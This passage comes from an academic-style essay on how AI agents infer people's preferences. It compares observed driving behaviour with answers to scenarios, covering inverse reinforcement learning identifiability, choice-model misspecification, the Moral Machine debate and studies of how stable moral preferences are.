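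$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{gap} + (1 - w) \times \text{time saved} - c \times (1 - \text{gap})$$

Here c measures how much small gaps bother her. Suppose that w is always 0.2, and that c is 0 when she drives and 0.6 when she is a passenger. The same owner then ranks the manoeuvres differently in the two roles:

| Manoeuvre | Reward as driver | Reward as passenger |
|---|---|---|
| A, cut in | 0.74 | 0.20 |
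| B, wait for a space | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| C, stay behind | 0.26 | 0.20 |

An IRL algorithm trained on her driving could infer w correctly and still produce a car that makes her uncomfortable. Another year of demonstrations wouldn't help, because c is zero in all of them. To learn c, the software needs evidence from her time as a passenger.

Actions can also provide that evidence. In *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) studied partly automated cars, whose drivers must supervise and can take over. They found that pressing the brake was among the main factors correlated with people's preferences about the car's driving style. A person who brakes while the car is driving her can reveal what she wants when she is being driven. So when an owner's driving conflicts with her ratings of a ride, the conflict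 may have more to do with whether she is driving or being driven than with whether she is acting or answering.

Her unease could also fade as she gets used to the car. Sajednia and colleagues found that trust plays an important part in preferences, and Saljoqi and colleagues found that trust rose with exposure to adaptive cruise control. But *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports that people's sense of discomfort stayed fairly stable over a year. A car could start with her passenger ratings and occasionally check whether they still hold, rather than assuming she will come to want her own driving style.

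### When answers mispredict behaviour

In most of these studies, passengers rated rides they had just experienced. When someone only imagines a situation, her answer may be further from what she would do. In one version of this problem, which economists call hypothetical bias, people say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real.

List and Gallet pooled 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments across its 28 studies was 1.35, though a few ratios were much larger. The bias therefore exists but is often moderate, and its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the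 question.

Exaggerating every consideration equally wouldn't change an owner's ranking of the merges, but exaggerating one more than another can. Suppose her true weights are 0.25 on the gap and 0.75 on time. If she overstates the gap's importance threefold, perhaps because caution sounds responsible, she will appear to weigh the two equally. The car will then wait for a space, although she would prefer it to cut in.

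People's answers to comparisons may match their actions better than their answers to questions about payment do. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss towns that had held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. When the survey showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of characteristics such as country of origin were, on average, within about two percentage points of their effects in the real votes. However, a voter in a secret ballot gives up almost nothing, so the study doesn't show that comparisons stay accurate when acting on a preference requires a large sacrifice.

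In moral choices, the gap between answers and actions can be much larger. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people £20 that they could keep only by letting another person receive painful electric shocks. Most people who were asked hypothetically said they wouldn't do this for money. When participants believed the choice was real, nearly everyone kept some of the money. In a second experiment, participants' hypothetical answers moved closer to the real choices when they were given more detail, including what they stood to gain. People given only a bare description had apparently imagined a situation in which the right thing was easy to do.

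Patil and colleagues (2014) compared written dilemmas with the same dilemmas in virtual reality on a desktop screen. Many people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several in the written version chose to do it in the virtual one. The difference depended on which version they saw first, so part of it may come from having already thought about the problem. Francis and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, used a more immersive set-up and also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person when they had to act. The victims in both experiments were animated figures, so virtual reality made the choice more vivid without making the stakes real.

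Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made the choice seem real. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that the five would receive an electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. Of the 192 people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 others who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it. The participants had also answered a set of traditional trolley dilemmas beforehand, and those answers didn't predict who pressed the button.

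Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that psychologists use trolley dilemmas mainly to study how people think about moral conflicts, and that predicting behaviour was never the dilemmas' main strength. This is a reasonable defence of the dilemmas as a research tool, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to use someone's answers to decide what a machine should do. The switch from people to mice may also explain some of the failure to predict behaviour, since a person can have different principles for each. It wouldn't explain the difference between 84% and 66%, because both groups considered the same mice.

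A designer can't correct for these differences between answers and actions with a single adjustment. Compared with their answers, people acted more selfishly in the experiment with money and shocks, and were more willing to harm one animal to spare several in the experiment with mice. The triage programme's virtual-reality test provides no comparable figure for medics.

### Which record should the agent follow?

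Better measurements can show that an owner's answers and actions differ, but not which the car should follow, because that depends partly on what the designer is trying to do. If another car needs to predict whether she will cut in, it should rely on how she drives, even if she regrets driving that way. But her own car acts on her behalf, so her habits are a reason for it to drive the same way only if they reflect what she wants.

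There is a good case for trusting actions anyway. She loses time when she actually waits behind a lorry, but not when she only says that she would. Her driving may also reflect things she knows but can't put into words, such as which gaps are really safe. It seems presumptuous for software to decide that her behaviour is a mistake, because her answers may be wrong instead, as may be the case when someone insists that they love the opera but never goes.

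But behaviour can also come from habit, haste or weakness of will. A driver may cut in because she left home late, feel bad about it and do it again the next morning. A car that copied her would make the habit permanent and take away the chance that she might stop herself. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears et al., 2008) lists conditions in which choices are especially likely to depart from a person's real interests, including limited experience and decisions whose good and bad effects come at different times. Both apply to a new driver who takes a risk now to arrive sooner.

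Answering questions lets a person consider what she wants while she is outside the situation. When she isn't late or annoyed, she can say how she would like to be driven, and she can ask for something better than her own habits. The medics in the triage programme similarly answered without a casualty in front of them. But a person outside the situation can also overlook the drawbacks of what she asks for. A car's owner may say that she never wants it to cut in because she thinks of herself as considerate, and because nobody has told her that this would add ten minutes to her commute.

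Since her answers and actions can both mislead, many philosophers and economists would appeal to what she would want on reflection. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. On this view, answers and actions are both evidence of her true preferences, and neither automatically takes priority. Her driving is weaker evidence if she was in a hurry, as is her answer if she didn't know about the ten minutes.

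Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a person as if she had a perfectly rational inner self, with consistent preferences that only psychological errors hide. Nobody has shown that such a self exists. If someone worries more about small gaps after reading about a crash, it isn't clear whether the article corrected her preferences or distorted them. The appeal to reflection also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which facts are relevant. For example, a car company that wanted fewer insurance claims could show its customers many crashes and tell them very little about journey times.

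I find reflection more convincing as a procedure than as a theory of hidden preferences.

The software can show the owner both records, along with the facts missing from each, and ask again. For example, it could replay one of her merges from the passenger's seat, then a calmer one, and give the journey time for each. She might decide that her driving is a bad habit, that her earlier answer was too virtuous, or that she stands by both because driving and riding feel different. Her new answer deserves more weight than the old one because she had the missing information when she gave it.

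An agent should follow even its owner's considered preferences only on matters that are hers to decide. How much comfort to trade for time is mostly up to her, but if she cuts in front of another driver, that driver bears some of the risk. The experiment with electric shocks is a clearer example. The participants' behaviour showed that they would accept money even though someone else would be hurt. Some might have defended that choice after careful thought, but an agent acting for them would still have no right to hurt the other person.

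The procedure may also fail to produce a stable answer. If the owner sees both merges and both journey times, and still prefers one merge on Monday and the other on Thursday, she may have no settled preference. The car could then ask her at the start of each trip whether she is in a hurry.

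## Why can observed behaviour point to the wrong preferences?

Even if the owner of the merging car has settled preferences and wants the same things whether she is driving or riding, software that learns only from her driving could infer the wrong reward function. Several reward functions may produce the same driving, the software may treat her mistakes as intended, or it may assume the wrong link between her goals and her driving. A longer record of her driving helps with only some of these problems.

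### Different rewards, identical behaviour

The simplest example is a constant reward, such as Ng and Russell's reward of zero for everything, which makes any driving optimal. The Boltzmann model rules this out, because an owner who valued every option equally would choose at random, and a real owner doesn't. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the model's predictions. If each manoeuvre in the merging example were worth 1 more, an owner with w = 0.2 would still cut in 70% of the time. This ambiguity is harmless, because her ranking of the manoeuvres stays the same.

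Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. A designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to the next situation s′:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. Discounting the added terms and summing them along a trajectory cancels every potential except the one for the starting situation. That potential is the same whatever the person does next, so it can't affect her choices.

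For example, let the road ahead of the lorry have a potential of 10 and the road behind it 0, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward function adds 9 for overtaking, then subtracts 1 for every step the car stays in front. After discounting, the deductions also total 9, so overtaking has the same value as before. An observer therefore can't tell from the owner's driving whether she loves overtaking and dislikes being in front, or feels neither.

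Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much of a reward function behaviour leaves undetermined in general. Suppose there are ten situations with three actions in each, so there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three actions in each situation must add up to one, so even a perfect record of a person's behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves ten undetermined. This count applies to someone who chooses by an exponential rule like the Boltzmann model. If the person always takes the best action, the record shows only which action is best in each situation, and many more reward functions fit.

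How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the agent will use the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that the ambiguity in most kinds of evidence is harmless if the agent only needs the best policy for the environment that the evidence came from, but it can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose the owner drives in a simulator where other drivers always brake to let her in. Cutting in never causes a crash there, so her driving is consistent with any reward for crashing, including a large positive one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes, an action's learned reward in the new environment could be anything wherever its outcome probabilities have changed. A sensible designer would assume that crashes are bad, but that assumption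 would not come from the demonstrations.

### Watching under different conditions

With a different discount factor, the two reward functions in the overtaking example no longer predict the same driving. If the owner counts each step half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5), the deductions add up to only 1, and the shaped reward function makes overtaking worth 8 more than the original does. With γ = 0.99, it makes overtaking worth 90 less.

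Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour from one reward function under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines the reward function up to a constant. Different environments help because a reward attached to an action stays the same when the action's results change. On a road where half of all attempts to overtake fail, someone with the shaped reward function would still receive a reward of 9 for each failed attempt, so she would be more eager to keep trying than someone with the original function. Comparing environments works only if rewards depend only on the situation and the action. If they also depend on what happens next, shaping doesn't change behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor.

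The result is hard to apply to one person's preferences. Comparing two drivers with different planning horizons doesn't work, because they may also want different things. Watching the same owner on different roads is more practical, but the roads have to differ in ways that affect her choices. If they are too similar, small errors in estimating her behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

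Her discount factor is also unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a toy problem in which software must estimate the discount factors of two experts from their demonstrations. For every estimate, there was a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour exactly, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. In the paper's full test problems, however, only the true discount factors could reproduce all the experts' behaviour.

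Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the environments in which it observes the person. They distinguish superficial ambiguity from ambiguity that a better experiment can remove. If the algorithm can use any environment, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. This freedom is realistic in a simulator, where the software could change the lorry's speed or the spacing of the traffic, but not on a public road. They also give a method for choosing the most useful environment when only some are available.

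Comparison queries could in principle reveal more about the reward than driving does. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that can happen. This depends on the person making mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, because how often she picks the worse option shows how much better the other one is. An owner who never made mistakes would choose C over A whether C were better by 0.01 or by 10.

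### An owner who wants the opposite

So far, the owner has at least been trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. The table shows three owners who always cut in.

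| Owner | Rewards for A, B and C | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.74, 0.52, 0.26 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −0.74, −0.52, −0.26 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0, 0, 0 | Cuts in whatever the rewards are |

The anti-rational owner would much rather stay behind the lorry, but she always acts against her preferences. A fourth possibility is that she wants to do everything she does, including scraping the kerb on the way home. Watching her on more roads doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can account for her behaviour in every possible situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the planner is free to vary.

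An agent that doesn't know which explanation is right can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have got and the reward it gets, measured by the person's real reward function. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

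1. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The habitual explanation needs little more than that description, because "she does this and wants nothing" takes only a few extra instructions. It is therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions. The anti-rational explanation is therefore about as short as the rational one.
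4. An explanation that people would accept has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad each one is. Her behaviour doesn't contain all this information, so the explanation is probably longer than the habitual one.

The second step doesn't require a list of habits for every road and pattern of traffic, which would be enormous. The program can calculate what a rational owner who values time would do, output the answer, and record her reward function as zero. The goal of saving time is then part of the calculation but isn't recorded as hers.

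The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational even in a standard puzzle. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could make any explanation short. The argument still shows that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out absurd answers.

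It is implausible that an ordinary driver is pursuing the opposite of what she wants, but the same difficulty is more troubling when both explanations of a person's behaviour are plausible. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But if the software models her as overvaluing immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

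### Separating goals from mistakes

One remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which in the Boltzmann model means that β is positive. Data can't establish this, because β = −5 with every reward reversed gives the same probabilities as β = 5 with the original rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. A positive β excludes the anti-rational owner, but it doesn't show whether someone who regularly cuts in has a bad habit or a real preference.

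Evidence about how a person reached a decision could help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a strong hand and matches his bet. If she did so because her cards will probably win, she wants the money. If she did so because his confidence convinced her that he will win, she wants him to have it. Her bet alone can't distinguish these cases. A programmer could check a program's reasoning by reading its code, but nobody can yet read a person's goals from their brain as precisely.

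Asking her is easier, and most people would trust a sincere explanation. But formally, speaking is also behaviour, so an anti-rational owner could describe the opposite of what she wants. Her answers help only if the software assumes some link between them and her goals, such as that she usually tells the truth. This assumption is modest, but scenario elicitation depends on one like it as much as IRL depends on assumptions about driving.

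Software could also learn a person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators on small navigation tasks. Some demonstrators were overconfident about where a move would take them, some were too cautious, and others looked only a few steps ahead or gave in to nearby rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. In one version, they trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In another, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In both, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks.

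Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. The researchers concluded that agents need a middle way between learning everything from data and building in known biases. Better networks might reduce the loss, but training on known rewards requires tasks where somebody already knows what the person wants.

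Mistakes can even help reveal a person's preferences if the software models them correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers, so her path does reveal it.

### When the choice model is wrong

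Ordinary IRL assumes a planner instead of learning one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred preferences are wrong too. They did this for three standard models, assuming unlimited data. One of these models, maximum causal entropy, is related to maximum entropy IRL but handles random outcomes correctly.

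| Assumed model | When the best policies are sure to be right | When the ranking of all policies is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann | If she takes the best action more often than any worse one | If nothing except β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | In fewer cases than for Boltzmann | If nothing except the setting for randomness is wrong |

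The Boltzmann model works well even when an owner's errors don't follow its exponential formula, provided that her best action is still her most frequent one in every situation. This is a good reason to prefer it to assuming that she never makes a mistake.

A wrong β is harmless only when the software can compensate by making all the rewards larger or smaller. It can't do this in the merging example, because the two weights must add up to one. Suppose an owner with w = 0.2 chooses with β = 10, but the software assumes β = 5. She cuts in 89% of the time, which is more often than any permitted weight predicts at β = 5. The best fit is therefore w = 0, which would mean that she doesn't care about the gap at all.

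None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting error can be on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. A tiny mistake in the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can lead to an error of about 0.5, at which the learned reward function is almost unrelated to the true one.

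In the overtaking example, if the potential ahead of the lorry were 1,000 instead of 10, the shaped reward function would still fit the owner's driving perfectly at γ = 0.9. But if the true discount factor were 0.901, that reward function would undervalue overtaking by about 10. Raising the potential further would increase the error without limit.

These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often they occur. Restricting the candidates to reward functions with weights on only the gap and the time saved may avoid the problem, because such functions couldn't contain such a potential. The restriction helps only if the true reward function is still one of the candidates, which it won't be if the designer has left out something the owner cares about. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the learned reward functions and combining behaviour with other evidence.

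### A driver who misjudges distances

A wrong assumption can cause trouble even in the simplest version of the merging example. Suppose the owner weighs the gap and the time evenly (w = 0.5) but overestimates gaps. She believes cutting in leaves a gap of 0.4, when it leaves 0.1. To her, cutting in seems worth 0.65 and waiting for a space 0.55, so with β = 5 she cuts in 48% of the time.

The software measures the gaps correctly and is built on the assumption that she does too. Even with unlimited data, its best fit is w = 0.39, which describes someone in more of a hurry than she is. Under that weight, cutting in scores 0.59 and waiting scores 0.54, so the car cuts in, although she would have preferred to wait if she had seen the gap correctly. More driving data would only narrow the estimate around the wrong weight.

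If the designer knew that she sees 0.1 as 0.4, the software could use her estimate in the choice model and recover the correct weight of 0.5. The designer could measure her error by giving her a known goal, such as stopping two metres behind a parked car. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a similar method, which infers a person's beliefs about how a machine responds. This approach works only for errors that the designer thinks to model. The owner's judgement in a quiet car park also may not match her judgement on a motorway.

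### Demonstrations from people who can't do the task well

Someone who steers a robot arm into a cup may have been trying to go round it. Random slips like this mostly lower β, the estimate of how closely a person's actions follow their preferences, so the software needs more demonstrations but can still find the right reward function. Systematic errors are worse because they can mislead the software about what the person wants. If a simulator's steering responds late and the owner keeps ending up closer to the lorry than she intended, the software will infer that she likes small gaps.

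Someone who can't perform a task well can often still tell a better attempt from a worse one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes ranked demonstrations, which may all be poor, and learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the better ones, using the same formula as for comparison queries. The agent then looks for behaviour with a still higher total. In Atari games and simulated robot movement, the agent often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method still worked when the ranking contained some errors.

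A later method doesn't need a person to do the ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum train a policy to copy the demonstrator, then add increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. They rank the results by assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. This assumption is reasonable if the demonstrator performs much better than random, but the method can't correct a mistake that she makes every time.

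Both methods extrapolate, which suits a video game, where a higher score is always better. This works less well for an owner with an ideal gap. If she demonstrates gaps of one, one and a half and two seconds and ranks the longest best, the software may rate ten seconds higher still. A designer would need demonstrations or answers on both sides of her ideal gap to prevent this.

### Dangers that she never drives into

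A good driver's record contains almost no crashes. If she always acts optimally, her driving shows that the situations she avoids are not worth entering, but not how bad each one is. Her record may include neither scraping a barrier nor hitting a pedestrian, so a reward function that treats them as equally bad would fit it. The difference in how bad they are matters when an autonomous car can avoid only one of them.

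In theory, the Boltzmann model solves this because it gives every action some chance of happening. But with β = 5, she would take an action worth 2 less than the best one about once for every 22,000 times she took the best one. Learning about serious dangers this way would take more driving than anyone does, and would require her to have the accidents.

Recorded failures can supply some of the missing evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis et al., 2016) describes a way to learn from examples of what to avoid as well as examples of success. For cars, crash records could provide the examples of what to avoid, but they don't show how a particular owner ranks one kind of crash against another. Active IRL and ReQueST can supply more evidence through simulation, although their tests used simulated people.

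### Choices that she didn't have

The software can also misread a situation where the owner had no choice. Suppose dense traffic on her morning commute forces her to stay behind the lorry. If the software assumes that she could have cut in or waited for a space, one such morning makes the cautious candidate 64% likely. Five make it 98% likely, although she has revealed nothing about w. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and found that it can be catastrophic in some cases.

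The remedy is to record what she could have done as well as what she did. The car's sensors can measure the spaces in the next lane, and the software can leave out manoeuvres for which there was no room. It will sometimes be wrong about what she noticed or felt able to do, since she may not have seen a space that the sensors measured as long enough. A simulator gives the designer more control over the options, and can repeat the same merge with lighter traffic. If she still stays behind the lorry when there is an obvious space, that is better evidence that she prefers to stay there.

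## Why can answers to scenarios point to the wrong preferences?

The designer who writes the scenarios chooses the person's options and how they differ, and the person's answers can only be about those differences. Even when the scenarios are well written, people may answer inconsistently, the screen may leave out something important, or the software may misinterpret an answer.

### Considerations that the script leaves out

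Suppose the owner of the merging car doesn't mind small gaps (w = 0.2) but hates forcing the driver behind her to brake. The designer has considered only the gap and the time saved. When the software shows her A (cut in) and C (stay behind the lorry), she picks C, because cutting in would make someone brake. After three such answers, the software assigns a fairly high probability to her being cautious (w = 0.8). Even when nobody is behind her, the car won't take a small gap ahead that she would happily accept.

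The best-known dispute about scripted scenarios concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey about what a self-driving car should do when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each question showed two possible accidents and asked which the car should choose. The accidents varied along nine dimensions, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The paper estimates from these choices how much each dimension mattered. For example, people tended to spare the young over the old and high-status characters over low-status ones.

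Nobody taking the survey could say that a victim's sex or status shouldn't count. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered by questioning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to say which of two groups a car should save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick one chose to save the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

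Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the first two options in this survey mentioned killing and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions. When the choice was between men and women, 92.6% still chose equality, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

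Unpublished Moral Machine data covers 585,531 users who also set a slider for each dimension after answering the scenarios, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Their settings matched the scenario results in showing strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where users favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but set the slider to equality.

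The two methods still give different results for age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider users clearly favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices, which may have kept some people close to those choices. Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that "equal" is also ambiguous, and they propose impartiality instead. Treating people equally could mean tossing a coin between one child and two pensioners, or counting each life once and saving the pensioners.

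Neither side's data can show what people think about dimensions that the survey left out, such as race, religion and disability, which Bigman and Gray mention. If the survey had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars.

A designer can catch some omissions by asking an open question first. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Before showing them any patients, the researchers asked what should count. Almost everyone mentioned age without prompting. The comparisons that followed described patients by six features, which included the years of life a patient stood to gain but not age. They also included weekly working hours, which most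 people thought irrelevant. An open question can therefore reveal both missing and irrelevant features, but only for considerations that come to mind. The car's owner may not think of the driver behind until she sees a merge that makes him brake.

### Leaving the scenarios to a computer

Another reply is that people needn't judge scenarios one by one. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes this for military simulations, which can run through far more situations than a person could review. People first choose the ethical measures, such as harm to civilians. The computer then explores the scenarios and returns a few courses of action, and the commander picks one.

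This covers more situations, but it still judges them by the same considerations. Akay and colleagues assume that someone has already designed good measures, and they leave anything unmeasurable for the commander to assess at the end. In the merging example, the computer could try a million merges but score them only on gap and time. If the three it returned all made the driver behind brake, the owner would have no good option to choose.

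The computer also has to decide how much weight to give each measure, and the proposal bases this on how the measure varies across simulated situations. Even casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, according to the proposal, because a measure that hardly varies can't help to separate the options. But how well a measure separates the options is different from how much anyone cares about it. Akay and colleagues accept this and rely on the commander to have approved scales whose ranges already reflect importance, though importance is much of what preference learning is supposed to find out.

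The simplest of their three formulas doesn't even do what they intend. For each measure, it takes the share p<sub>i</sub> of the total variance that occurs under course of action i, and sets

$$\text{weight} \propto -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two courses of action, a measure that varies equally under both gets a score of 1, while one that varies nine times as much under one as under the other gets 0.47. The first measure therefore gets 68% of the weight, although the paper argues that measures with similar variance under every course of action should count for less. The score depends only on how the variance is divided between the courses of action, so a measure that barely varied under either could get the same 68%.

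The literature behind the proposal also includes interactive methods, in which the computer's suggestions alternate with a person's judgements. These seem more promising for a personal agent, because an owner who noticed that all three merges made someone brake could add that as a criterion and run the search again.

### The same question, a different answer

Even a complete script is little use if people answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Most surveys can't detect this because each question appears only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. The analysis covered 19 people in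 the first study and 52 in the second.

In the second study, each recurring pair appeared twice per session. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs, compared with 12% to 14% on three pairs that divided the participants. The paper's abstract gives a range of about 10% to 18% for controversial cases across both studies, and its discussion gives 10% to 15%. At a departure rate of 14%, spread across people as it was in this study, two answers from the same person to the same hard question will differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

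Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. There is also no evidence that they were rushing. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. The clearest pattern was that people were less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for preference learning because these close calls are also the questions that would identify a person's priorities most precisely.

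Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. The researchers then grouped participants by how stable their answers and models were. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict two contradictory answers to the same pair.

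How a designer should respond when a person's answers change depends on the cause. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they want, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

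Suppose the owner picks C over A three times on Monday and A over C three times on Thursday. The calculation from the merging example doesn't account for the order of the six answers and gives the even-handed candidate (w = 0.5) a probability of 95%, so the car would wait for a space. That would be reasonable if she were torn between A and C. But Thursday's answers should count for more if she had changed her mind, and Monday's should count for more if she was exhausted on Thursday.

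The order of different questions can matter too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that professional philosophers' judgements about trolley-type dilemmas depended on which dilemma came first, about as much as other people's did. Shuffling the order keeps it from biasing everyone in the same direction, but each person's answers still depend partly on the order she got. Asking a few questions twice, on different days, at least shows how large the problem is, though this would be hard to fit into the triage studies, which already had too few probes. Even a stable answer may be false, because all these patients were imaginary and someone can consistently overstate her generosity.

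### When the next question depends on the last answer

Unreliable answers do more harm when an algorithm chooses its own queries, because each answer also affects which query comes next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such algorithms with random questions. They used simulated respondents, whose preferences they could change partway through.

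Both algorithms learned faster than random questioning before the simulated person's preferences changed. How well they recovered afterwards depended on how complicated the choices were. In one test, the person first weighed several features, then used only the most important one. With five features and a switch after ten questions, the better algorithm was ahead of random questioning again within ten more. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, neither algorithm regained its lead by the 50th question, and they sometimes did worse than random questioning. They recovered worst when the person adopted entirely new priorities.

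The algorithms also lost much of their advantage when people reasoned in ways that the model couldn't represent. The algorithms assumed that people judge options by a weighted sum, as the merging example does. But half of the 20 people in the kidney interviews used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum. For instance, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. When the simulated people used if-then rules, the algorithms' questions were at best slightly better than random ones. The algorithms' advantage also shrank when people relied on facts that the algorithms didn't have.

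Ordinary hesitation did less harm. When a simulated person's priorities stayed fixed and only her choices between nearly equal options were unreliable, the better algorithm still outperformed asking random questions. When her priorities themselves shifted from question to question, it outperformed random questions only if the shifts were small.

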